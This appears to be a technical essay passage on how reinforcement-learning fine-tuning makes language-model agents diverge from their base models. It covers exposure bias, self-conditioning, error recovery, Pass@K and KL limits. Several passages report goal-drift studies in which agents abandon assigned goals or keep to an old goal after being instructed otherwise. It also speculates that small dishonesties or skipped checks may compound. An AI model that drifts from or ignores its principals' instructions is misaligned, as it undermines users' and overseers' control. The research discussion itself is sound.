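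The descendant's practice in its own states also helps only with the kinds of states that arise in training. Wang and colleagues' models wrote at most 4,096 tokens per response during training, so they had no practice at continuing a 50,000-token attempt. On tasks much longer than those in training, the descendant could be as unprepared as the cloned driver.

In imitation learning, the expert is often a person whose action probabilities are unknown and who cannot label every state. Researchers comparing a base model with its descendant have full access to both, so they can sample rollouts from either and compute both models' probabilities after every prefix. The choice of prefixes can completely change the result of the comparison.

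Suppose that at each step on the base model's usual path, the descendant has a 0.001 chance of making a choice that the base model never makes, and that after this choice the two models never agree again. On prefixes from the base model, the average total variation distance between them is 0.001, however long the rollouts are. On 1,000-step rollouts from the descendant, it is 0.368, because the descendant spends more than a third of its steps in states that the base model never reaches. Someone who measured the difference only on the base model's text would conclude that the two models were nearly identical. To avoid this mistake with an agent, they would need to measure the difference on rollouts from the descendant that are as long as its full tasks.

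## Exposure bias, self-conditioning and recovery in language models

Pretraining is behaviour cloning on human text. At each position, the model receives the correct preceding words and learns to predict the next one. This is called teacher forcing. When the model later generates text, it receives its own words instead, including any mistakes. Exposure bias is this mismatch between training and generation. It raises the same worry as the cloned driver who drifts towards the verge, but researchers can easily test for it in a language model by putting mistakes of their choice into the preceding text.

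### Early remedies and measurements

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that an early mistake can take a model into states it never met in training, where it may make more mistakes. Their remedy randomly gives the model either the true previous word or one of its own at each training position, and uses the model's own words more often as training proceeds. On image captions, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the model's own words from the start cut the score to 11.2, because the model had a hard time learning the task. Exposure to its own mistakes may not explain the whole gain, since mixing in random words also raised the score, to 29.2.

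Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the name "exposure bias" and pointed out that this remedy is flawed because the target word stays the same whatever the model has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", training teaches it to write "walk" again. Much like today's recipes, their method starts from a policy trained on correct text, then uses RL to reward complete outputs that the model has generated. It beat several strong baselines on summarization, translation and captioning.

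Neither paper measured how much harm exposure bias does. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did so in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* by giving a small transformer trained on Wikipedia four kinds of opening to continue: real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulated, the model should continue real text much better than its own, and the gap should widen with longer openings.

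They found almost no gap. For openings of 20 to 60 words, the quality score after real text was between 0.998 and 1.003 times the score after the model's own text, with no clear trend. Shuffling the words lowered quality more, with ratios rising from 1.06 to 1.10, but the model still wrote fairly good text. They called this ability self-recovery and concluded that the field might have overestimated exposure bias.

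Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-2. They treated a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert and measured how far the original model diverged from it on text the original had generated. In imitation learning theory, if the average error per token is ε, the total error over T tokens lies between Tε, when errors do not accumulate, and T²ε in the worst case. In texts of up to 512 tokens, accumulation added 39% to the total error with random sampling and 61% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding also made the text far more repetitive.

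The effect is modest, although Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. Over 512 tokens, the total was 39% above the lower limit, while the upper limit is 512 times the lower one. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so it would be only about 5% after 60 tokens, the longest opening in the comparison by He and colleagues. The difference in length may therefore explain part of the disagreement.

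### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

The best-known version of this worry comes from a March 2023 slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

The same expression appears in the coupling limit, where it gives the lowest possible chance that two models with a per-step distance of e write identical text. That result doesn't depend on any assumption about mistakes, but using the expression as the chance of a correct answer requires assuming that errors are independent, that their rate is constant, and that the model never repairs one.

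Independence matters because, at the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more answers without any errors. Suppose that one in ten 100-token answers contains ten errors and the rest contain none. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of the answers are free of errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

A constant rate is hard to check from accuracy alone, since harder problems also tend to take longer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the answer at one point in a chain of reasoning with the answer after further reasoning in the same chain. In mathematics models with up to 8 billion parameters, further reasoning rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Accuracy declined with length in earlier work largely because of which chains were still running at each length.

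Correcting errors changes the result most. If a model later corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate in the example falls from 1% to 0.1%, and about 90% of 100-token answers are correct. Reasoning models often recheck and revise earlier lines, so a wrong token doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

The formula also has an optimistic reading. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps that a model has an even chance of completing without error:

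number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(accuracy per step)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect in a short test, therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use the formula behind these figures only as an illustration, and their experiments show that real models violate its assumptions.

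### Key tokens and the rest

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun by dividing tokens into two groups. Key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, depend on distant context and carry a substantial risk of error. Grammar and the nearby text largely determine the other tokens, so their error rate is low and falls as context accumulates. With k key tokens in an answer of n tokens,

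probability of a correct answer ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the second error rate is close to zero, reliability depends on k. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that k grows more slowly than n, and may stop growing once the main points of an answer are settled. If k does stop growing, further length would not reduce reliability.

The evidence they cite supports some parts of this model much better than others.

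| Part of the model | Evidence cited | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Few tokens are key | About 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context | A measurement, but of dependence on context, not of whether an error would ruin the answer |
| The number of key tokens grows slowly | A compression method discards 99% of the context and loses under 1.5% of accuracy | An inference from how much context a model needs to keep |
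| Errors on other tokens approach zero | Models predict better where their internal representations are simpler | An inference, with no measured error rate |
| Errors at key tokens vary between attempts | Majority voting over several answers adds 17.9 points on a mathematics benchmark | A measurement across attempts, not along one answer |

The argument depends on the claim about growth, which the 9% figure does not support. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k is proportional to n and the decay is still exponential. With an error rate of 1% at key tokens and none elsewhere, an answer of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and is correct 40% of the time, but an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 and is correct 0.01% of the time. The longer answer would also be correct 40% of the time only if k stopped at 90. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates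 together on one benchmark, and that their decay curves come from argument rather than from fitting data. They also still assume that the model never repairs an error at a key token.

A uniform error rate is a poor description of text, but how quickly reliability falls with length remains an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an upper limit on accumulated error when output tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, and a lower limit when many distant tokens depend on one another. In the same theory, a perfect checker that occasionally corrects the text reduces the accumulation. These results concern idealized tasks.

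### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot plan them or because they cannot carry out the plan. To isolate execution, they gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of these words, supplied one per turn. At each turn, the model must look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report only the new total.

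Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. They were less reliable when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they had to combine this with the lookup.

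Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy might instead have fallen because the conversation had become too long, or because the model's earlier mistakes in it were causing new ones.

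To separate these causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. This varied the error rate of the history while keeping its length about the same.

- With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its level at turn 1. Length alone can explain this drop.
- As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and Sinha and colleagues describe the decline as sharp. Length cannot explain this part, and they call it self-conditioning.

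Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this decline comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to match the quality of the answers already in its history.

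Self-conditioning violates LeCun's assumptions by making later errors more likely, but it does not change the chance of a flawless run because it starts only after the first error. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns while its history is clean and on 5% once the history contains a mistake. It still completes 100 turns without error 37% of the time, but the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. The effect therefore matters most on tasks that tolerate a few mistakes but not many.

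The running-sum experiment covers only a narrow task, so it is uncertain whether other kinds of behaviour reinforce themselves in the same way. Sinha and colleagues connect their result to reports that the personality of larger models shifts more over long conversations. Their experiment makes it plausible, but did not test, that a skipped check or a small dishonesty makes the next one more likely. If it does, a slight change from RL in how often the first one occurs would affect much of the model's later behaviour.

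### What thinking models did differently

Developers use RL to train thinking models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong.

They offer two explanations. RL may have trained the models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern in the context. Or the chat format may be responsible, because it deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn independently. The words from all earlier turns remain in the conversation, so a model that reasons at length can recompute the total without relying on its last answer.

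Two further observations favour the second explanation. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and in models without thinking, keeping only the most recent turns in the context also reduced self-conditioning, without additional training. Dropping older turns works here because the task needs only the latest total, whereas many real tasks depend on details from much earlier.

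Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. But those models stopped reasoning unless the history showed their earlier reasoning, so the inserted errors had to appear in that reasoning too, and the result fits both explanations. Prompting models to check their previous totals helped Gemma3 in early turns, until the extra text filled the context window. It made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself.

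The experiment also compares thinking with no thinking, rather than a base model with its RL descendant. To find out what RL contributes, researchers would have to test the model before and after RL with the same inserted errors and the same format. The result shows that an RL-trained model can avoid self-conditioning when it reasons before answering, but it does not show that RL removed the underlying tendency.

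Thinking also let models do much more in a single turn. When asked to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 failed to add even four numbers from the dictionary, while its thinking version, R1, added more than 100. GPT-5, the strongest model in the 2025 comparison, added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

### Later tests of self-conditioning

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, followed up on this work with an older model, Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off. The model processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and recognize any record it had already seen. Scoring these parts separately showed that a long task can have several error rates. In 20 runs, the counter was never wrong, addition errors showed no clear trend, and errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.2% of steps in the first half to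 1.1% in the second.

The additional errors behind that rise came from duplicates of records seen 150 or 300 records earlier, which could occur only late in the run, and from new records that the model mistook for old ones. It missed duplicates of records seen 5 or 40 records earlier no more often in the second half than in the first, so the rise did not mean that it was getting worse at the same task.

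Serval then raised the counter by 10 in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number. When software repeated the correct count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. This failure to repair an error differs from self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues would score every step after the inserted error as correct, because the model updates its previous number properly. So a single disturbance can shift every later state even if the error rate per step never rises.

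The closest evidence from 2026 models concerns agents and does not replicate the running-sum test. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 got 66% of the remaining targets right when a note identified an earlier error, against 51% when the note was uninformative. For small models, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It links this to an earlier finding that a sentence becomes more likely each time it appears in the context, which is close to Sinha and colleagues' explanation.

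### Recovery within a response

Self-correction is much more common in thinking models than in ordinary instruction-trained ones. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared the two kinds at sizes of 3 to 9 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to label each response. Self-correction appeared in about 21% to 55% of the thinking models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of the instruction-trained models' responses.

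They also measured a recovery rate, which is the share of correct answers among responses that contain at least one reasoning failure.

| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

In mathematics, models can recover from an error, which contradicts LeCun's third assumption. But the thinking models still gave a wrong answer after most detected failures, and they did worse than the other models on the logic benchmark.

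The recovery rate is also a loose measure of repair, because the list of failures includes correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. Each of these lucky guesses counts as a recovery even though the model repaired nothing. Comparing several answers to the same question gives better evidence, because it rules out differences in difficulty between problems. When two versions of Qwen3-4B answered 250 mathematics problems eight times each, responses with self-correction were more accurate than those without, by 27 percentage points for the thinking version and 8 points for the instruction-trained version. However, a model might also correct itself more often when it is already close to the solution.

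### The double effect of RL

RL can reduce exposure bias by training a model on its own outputs, but it also changes which states the model reaches. Ranzato and colleagues built both effects into their 2015 method, in which the model starts from the policy learned on correct text and then "slowly deviates" from it to use its own predictions.

To illustrate how the two effects interact, suppose a hypothetical base model and its RL descendant behave identically while their reasoning is sound, and each has a 1% chance of making an error per step. After an error, the base model has a 2% chance of repairing it at each step, while the descendant has a 20% chance.

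| Over a long response | Base model | RL descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with an unrepaired error | 33% | 5% |
| Average total variation distance between the two models, measured on this model's text | 0.06 | 0.009 |

The models differ only in states with an unrepaired error, where the distance between them is 0.18. The descendant leaves those states quickly, so the average distance on its own text is small, and this average shrinks as the descendant gets better at recovery. Yet the share of steps with an unrepaired error differs by 28 percentage points between the two models. Measuring only on the descendant's text therefore misses most of the difference, just as measuring only on the base model's text missed it in the earlier case of a choice that the base model never makes. Measuring on rollouts from both models guards against both mistakes.

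Recovery also leaves the descendant in a different state from the one the base model would have reached. A response that contains a mistake, the word "Wait" and a correction differs both from one that was right from the start and from one that leaves the mistake uncorrected. RL makes such passages more common, and everything the model writes next depends on them. A descendant can therefore make fewer errors in the states it reaches while spending more time in states the base model rarely produced. The base model's behavior in its usual states is weak evidence of how the descendant will behave in these less familiar ones.

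The reward also determines what counts as an error. Training on final answers teaches a model to repair mistakes that would change the answer, but doesn't directly teach it to repair other faults, such as a misleading explanation that leaves the answer intact. These faults can persist in the context like Serval's wrong counter.

*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) measured the beneficial effect directly, though in a model that generates stock-market messages instead of language. After pretraining, the model's divergence from real market data grew 3.1-fold over 500 generated messages. After further training on its own rollouts, with a KL limit and a reward for sequences that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, the divergence grew 2.3-fold. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining did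 not improve realism. The reward favored output that resembled the original data, so reducing errors and staying close to that data were the same goal. RL on mathematics or coding tasks rewards success instead, so the two goals can conflict.

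## What multi-turn reinforcement learning changes in agents

An RL descendant may act much like its base model until something goes wrong, and differ mainly in how it recovers. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents completed more tasks after RL, although their individual actions were on average no better than before. The trained agents' advantage appeared mainly after errors and late in long attempts.

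Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B using GRPO with a small KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. The prompt included the number of turns remaining, and the maximum number of turns depended on the task.

- In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the results of its unit tests and revises it, for up to 10 turns.
- In FrozenLake, it crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes in the ice, in up to 70 moves.
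- In BFCL, it calls software tools for up to 24 turns.
- In InterCode-SQL, it queries a database for up to 10 turns.
- In Terminal-Bench, it works at a command line for up to 50 turns.

The names Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B normally refer to models that have already been post-trained, so the comparison probably measures only what this last round of RL added. The difference from the purely pretrained model could be larger.

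### Actions before and after an error

Zhu and colleagues compared single actions by putting both 4B models in the same states and sampling 16 next actions from each. Half of the states came from each model's attempts. In DeepCoder-MT, an action's score was the share of unit tests that the submitted program passed. In FrozenLake, it was the value of the best possible play after the move, which falls by 5% for each additional step to the goal.

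They then repeated the comparison in states that followed an error. In FrozenLake, they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model edit the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the RL model's actions scored higher | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Same, after an injected error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
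| Tasks the base model completed from the error states | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Tasks the RL model completed from the error states | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Some of the other states in the first row may have been ties, so the base model did not necessarily do better in all of them. But the RL model's average score was also slightly lower than the base model's.

Zhu and colleagues call their injected errors proxies, because the agents did not make these mistakes themselves. A further test on BFCL used real failures. Both models generated the next action for 191 histories that ended in a faulty tool call, about half from each model. The RL model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the base model in 27.2%. This is stronger evidence that RL improves recovery than the running-sum experiment of Sinha and colleagues, which did not isolate the effect of RL.

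If an RL model completes more tasks than its base model, the equation behind DAgger's bound implies that its choices improve the outcome on average in the states it reaches. The outcome here is what happens when the base model finishes the task after each choice. Scores that don't show this improvement must therefore miss some of the benefit. In DeepCoder-MT, a program that fails more tests gets a lower score, even though it may help the agent find the bug. In FrozenLake, a detour around a hole lowers the score even if the agent has plenty of moves left. The scored states also came from both models' attempts, while the equation covers only states from the RL model's attempts.

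The choice of states also matters when interpreting the training records. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for complete attempts rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score for single actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured the single-action score on 512 fixed states from the base model's attempts, so it shows a decline in states the base model tends to reach. The RL model may do better in the states it now reaches.

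The decline can sometimes be avoided. GiGPO, an RL method that also compares different actions taken from the same state, improved single moves on FrozenLake. It did not consistently improve them on DeepCoder-MT, where attempts rarely return to the same state, so the method has fewer actions to compare.

Better recovery helps only when the agent can undo its mistakes. An agent that makes mistakes slightly more often but repairs most of them may complete more programming tasks. The same change could make the agent more dangerous when it is handling the only backup of a database, because it can't undo even its first mistake.

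### Why the number of turns matters

An agent that relies on recovery needs enough turns to recover. To test this, Zhu and colleagues used Pass@(K, T), a measure introduced in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). It is the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each attempt is limited to T turns. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B with eight attempts per task.

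| Task | Base, a quarter of the turns | RL, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern. The RL model did worse on all four tasks with a quarter of the turns, by as much as 11.3 percentage points on DeepCoder-MT, but better on all four with all the turns. A correct first submission would solve any problem in DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL, so the poor results there cannot be explained by the lower turn limit making problems impossible.

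The RL model's actions also scored slightly lower than the base model's early in an attempt and higher towards the end. This may be the recovery effect again, because an attempt stops when it succeeds, so late states come only from attempts that have not yet succeeded.

This result depends partly on how the turn limit is set during training. With a fixed, generous limit, a quick success and a slow one can receive the same reward, so training puts little pressure on the agent to get its first action right. Zhu and colleagues therefore varied the limit at random between 10% and 100% of the maximum, a method called BudgetMix. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 38.1% of the DeepCoder-MT problems with a quarter of the turns, more than either the base model or the ordinary RL model. With all the turns, it solved 61.2%, still more than either.

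*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) studies how the number of steps allowed in rollouts affects learning. On SWE-Gym, a set of real software repairs, Qwen3-8B scored 3% both before and after RL when the limit was 10 tool calls. With a limit of 40, it scored 4% before and 22% after. The longer runs also had twice as much room for text, so the number of calls may not explain the whole difference.

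Their results on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, show that RL can also help a lot in short tasks. In games that needed four steps and allowed six, RL raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5% to 55%. But for agents like those of Zhu and colleagues, a test with few turns could suggest that RL had changed little or even made the model worse, when it had substantially changed what the model does over a full attempt.

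### Plausible actions and improbable trajectories

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the RL model's actions were under the base model. They recorded both models attempting Terminal-Bench tasks and computed the base model's negative log-likelihood for each action. The average was 12.20 nats for the RL model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own.

The paper describes these as per-token figures, but its formula adds up the tokens in each action, and the figures only make sense as totals. Guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give 11.9 nats per token, and a trained model should do far better than that. As totals, the figures mean that the base model typically gave an RL action about one-seventh the probability it gave one of its own.

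Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the RL model's actions remain plausible under the base model, but similar likelihoods do not imply similar policies. Suppose the base model chooses at random between two equally likely commands and the RL model always chooses the first. The base model's negative log-likelihood is 0.69 nats for either model's choices, so this test would show no difference. Yet KL(R‖P) is 0.69 nats per choice, and the base model would match the RL model on all of 50 choices only once in about 10¹⁵ attempts.

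The cumulative log-likelihood ratio for a complete attempt is the sum of ln(R/P) over all its responses. It averaged about 228 nats for the RL model's successful attempts and 26 for the base model's. The action measure covers only the action's tokens, while this ratio also covers the reasoning before it. The two measures therefore do not show how much of the 228 nats comes from different commands and how much from different reasoning.

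The 26 nats for the base model's attempts are surprisingly high. The average ratio over everything the base model writes is −KL(P‖R), which cannot be positive. The average over successful attempts alone can be positive, since RL makes success more likely, but if the base model solves a task once in 100 attempts, the expected ratio over its successes is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The chance that an attempt sampled from the base model has a ratio of 26 nats or more is at most e⁻²⁶, about one in 200 billion.

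The sampling settings are a more likely cause. Zhu and colleagues ran their evaluations at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and with top-p sampling at 0.9. If they then scored the text with the models' unmodified probabilities, the ratio would rise wherever RL had raised the probability of a token that was already likely under the base model. For example, suppose RL raises the probability of "Done" from 0.90 to 0.95 and the sampling settings always select it. Each such choice adds 0.054 nats, so about 480 of them would add 26 nats.

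The same effect could inflate the 228 nats, so it is not a reliable estimate of trajectory KL. An appendix gives a better comparison by pairing attempts by the two models at the same task whose lengths differ by at most 10%, which should cancel some of this distortion. The RL model's attempts had a higher ratio by 185.9 nats on Terminal-Bench and by 805.8 on BFCL, so the gap is not due to longer responses. With ordinary sampling and no selection of attempts, the expected difference would equal KL(R‖P) plus KL(P‖R). The two models therefore probably diverge by a hundred nats or more over a complete attempt, far above the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the state shift.

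Zhai and colleagues tracked the divergence more directly while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Their K3 estimate of the KL divergence from the starting model was about 4 to 15 nats per attempt, or 0.03 to 0.08 nats per token the model wrote. These figures imply that the model wrote only about 130 to 190 tokens per attempt. At the same rate, a 5,000-token attempt would accumulate 150 to 400 nats. The training included a KL penalty, which discourages divergence. The software also capped the estimate at each token, so the true divergence may have been higher.

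### Whether the base model could have done it

A large trajectory KL can mean that RL taught the model something new or that it made a rare behaviour common. Researchers try to distinguish the two by giving the base model many attempts. Pass@K is Pass@(K, T) with a fixed turn limit. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

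*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that on single-turn tasks, RL models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them with many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The same pattern held in programming and visual reasoning. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

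Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 very hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also tested whether the RL models did worse at high K only because their answers varied less. When they raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

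*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar loss on the training questions themselves. With the same number of samples, RL runs eventually solved fewer of these questions than repeated sampling from the unchanged starting model. Both results suggest that RL can suppress behaviour as well as promote it, so a solution or useful habit that the base model occasionally produced may become too rare to observe.

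Yue and colleagues argue that the RL model's lines of reasoning were already present in the base model. Part of their evidence is that, on two competition problems, the base model assigned the RL model's answers about the same likelihood as its own more typical answers. This test has the same weakness as the action test on Terminal-Bench.

The Pass@K results give the small-update argument better support, since they show that the base model could solve most of these problems. But the argument depends on the two models behaving similarly in ordinary use, where each usually gets one attempt. If a behaviour appears once in 256 attempts before RL and in most attempts afterwards, users would see a different agent even though the base model could already produce that behaviour.

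In the multi-turn experiments of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, the RL models continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts increased to 128. This held on all five tasks, with both sizes of Qwen3 and with models from two other families.

These findings are consistent with the base models being able to produce the successful attempts, but only rarely. Suppose a task requires the right choice in each of 10 turns, and the base model makes each right choice half the time. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and has only a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. If RL raises the probability of each right choice to 0.9, the model succeeds in 35% of attempts and almost certainly succeeds at least once in 128. The base model often made each right choice but rarely made all 10 in the same attempt. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their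 results.

Zhai and colleagues make the stronger claim that RL for tool use expands what an agent can do. They trained their model on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, the RL model solved 81 at least once and the base model solved 77. The RL model solved five questions that the base model never solved, and failed on one that the base model did solve.

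This is weak evidence of a new capability. If each of the six questions that changed had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems not used in RL training, three changed in each direction. The base model may also be able to solve a question it failed 64 times, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time.

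With one attempt per question, the RL model scored slightly lower than the base model on two-search questions (33.5% against 36.3%). Both models also stopped improving much after two searches, so RL did not teach longer chains of searches. In the five questions that only the RL model solved, the two models again diverged after almost identical first searches. The base model found the right intermediate fact but failed to turn it into a useful second query.

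### Visited states and goal drift

These search experiments also come close to measuring which states the agents visit. The search engine always returned the same paragraph for the same query, so the sequence of queries determined what the agent read. In 64 attempts per question, the base model produced an average of 40.1 different sequences and the RL model 45.5. Most of the RL model's sequences (83.9%) did not appear in any of the base model's attempts at the same question.

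Much of that percentage could reflect chance rather than a state shift. The base model seldom repeats itself, so a second batch of its own attempts would also contain many new sequences. Zhai and colleagues did not report this comparison, so the effect of RL remains unknown.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents get stuck. It describes two RL-trained agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household. One repeated an invalid action until its steps ran out, and the other went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. To reduce such loops, the paper subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an action leads to an observation the agent has already seen. It compares agents trained with and without the penalty, so the results do not show whether RL caused the loops.

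*C3* (2026) compares RL-trained agents with the supervised fine-tuned model they started from. RL greatly reduced invalid actions. Loops of repeated queries occurred in 0.159% of attempts when the reward covered only the whole attempt, and in 0.474% when individual steps were also rewarded. A loop is visible only across several turns, so comparing single actions could miss this threefold difference.

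An agent's history can also help it recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors to see whether recovering from one error helps with a later one. Agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% of those of a different type. This could be learning within the task, the opposite of self-conditioning, but some types of error may be easier to repair every time. These figures don't compare recovery before and after RL.

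Studies of goal drift measure whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal over a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens and found some drift in all of them. It links the drift partly to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models in the same stock-trading simulation. The agent had to maximize profit while messages urged it to invest in companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal, apart from minor fluctuations. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal over the next 10 steps, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini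 consistently returned to it.

A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, the agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the goal in its instructions to reducing emissions. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the thinking version usually switched to the new goal.

These results weaken the last premise of the small-update argument, that dispositions seen in short tests carry over to long tasks. With the same parameters, Qwen3-235B looked reliable for 30 steps from a clean start and unreliable after a bad history. An RL descendant that reaches such histories more often than its base model would therefore behave differently even if both models responded to those histories in the same way. But Menon and colleagues compared finished models with one another, not with their base models, and the contrast between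 the standard and thinking versions does not isolate the effect of RL either.

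## Limits on total divergence and how a policy can spend them

Zhai and colleagues trained their search agent with a KL penalty, but they estimate that it still moved 4 to 15 nats from its starting model in each attempt. A penalty discourages divergence without limiting the total. To set a firm limit, developers can cap the KL at each token or over the whole episode. Only the episode cap keeps the limit on total divergence fixed as tasks get longer.

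### Penalties and caps

Suppose the reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1, and training subtracts a penalty of β times the trajectory KL. The starting model has no penalty, and the best policy must score at least as well after its penalty is subtracted, so its penalty can't exceed the reward it gains over the starting model. Its trajectory KL is therefore at most 1/β, which is 25 nats at β = 0.04 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. This limit grows with the number of turns only if the maximum reward does, as when each turn can add up to 1.

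| Limit | Largest trajectory KL over 1,000 tokens | Over 10,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with β = 0.04, for the best policy | 25 nats | 25 nats | 25 nats |
| Cap of 0.001 nats at each token | 1 nat | 10 nats | 1,000 nats |
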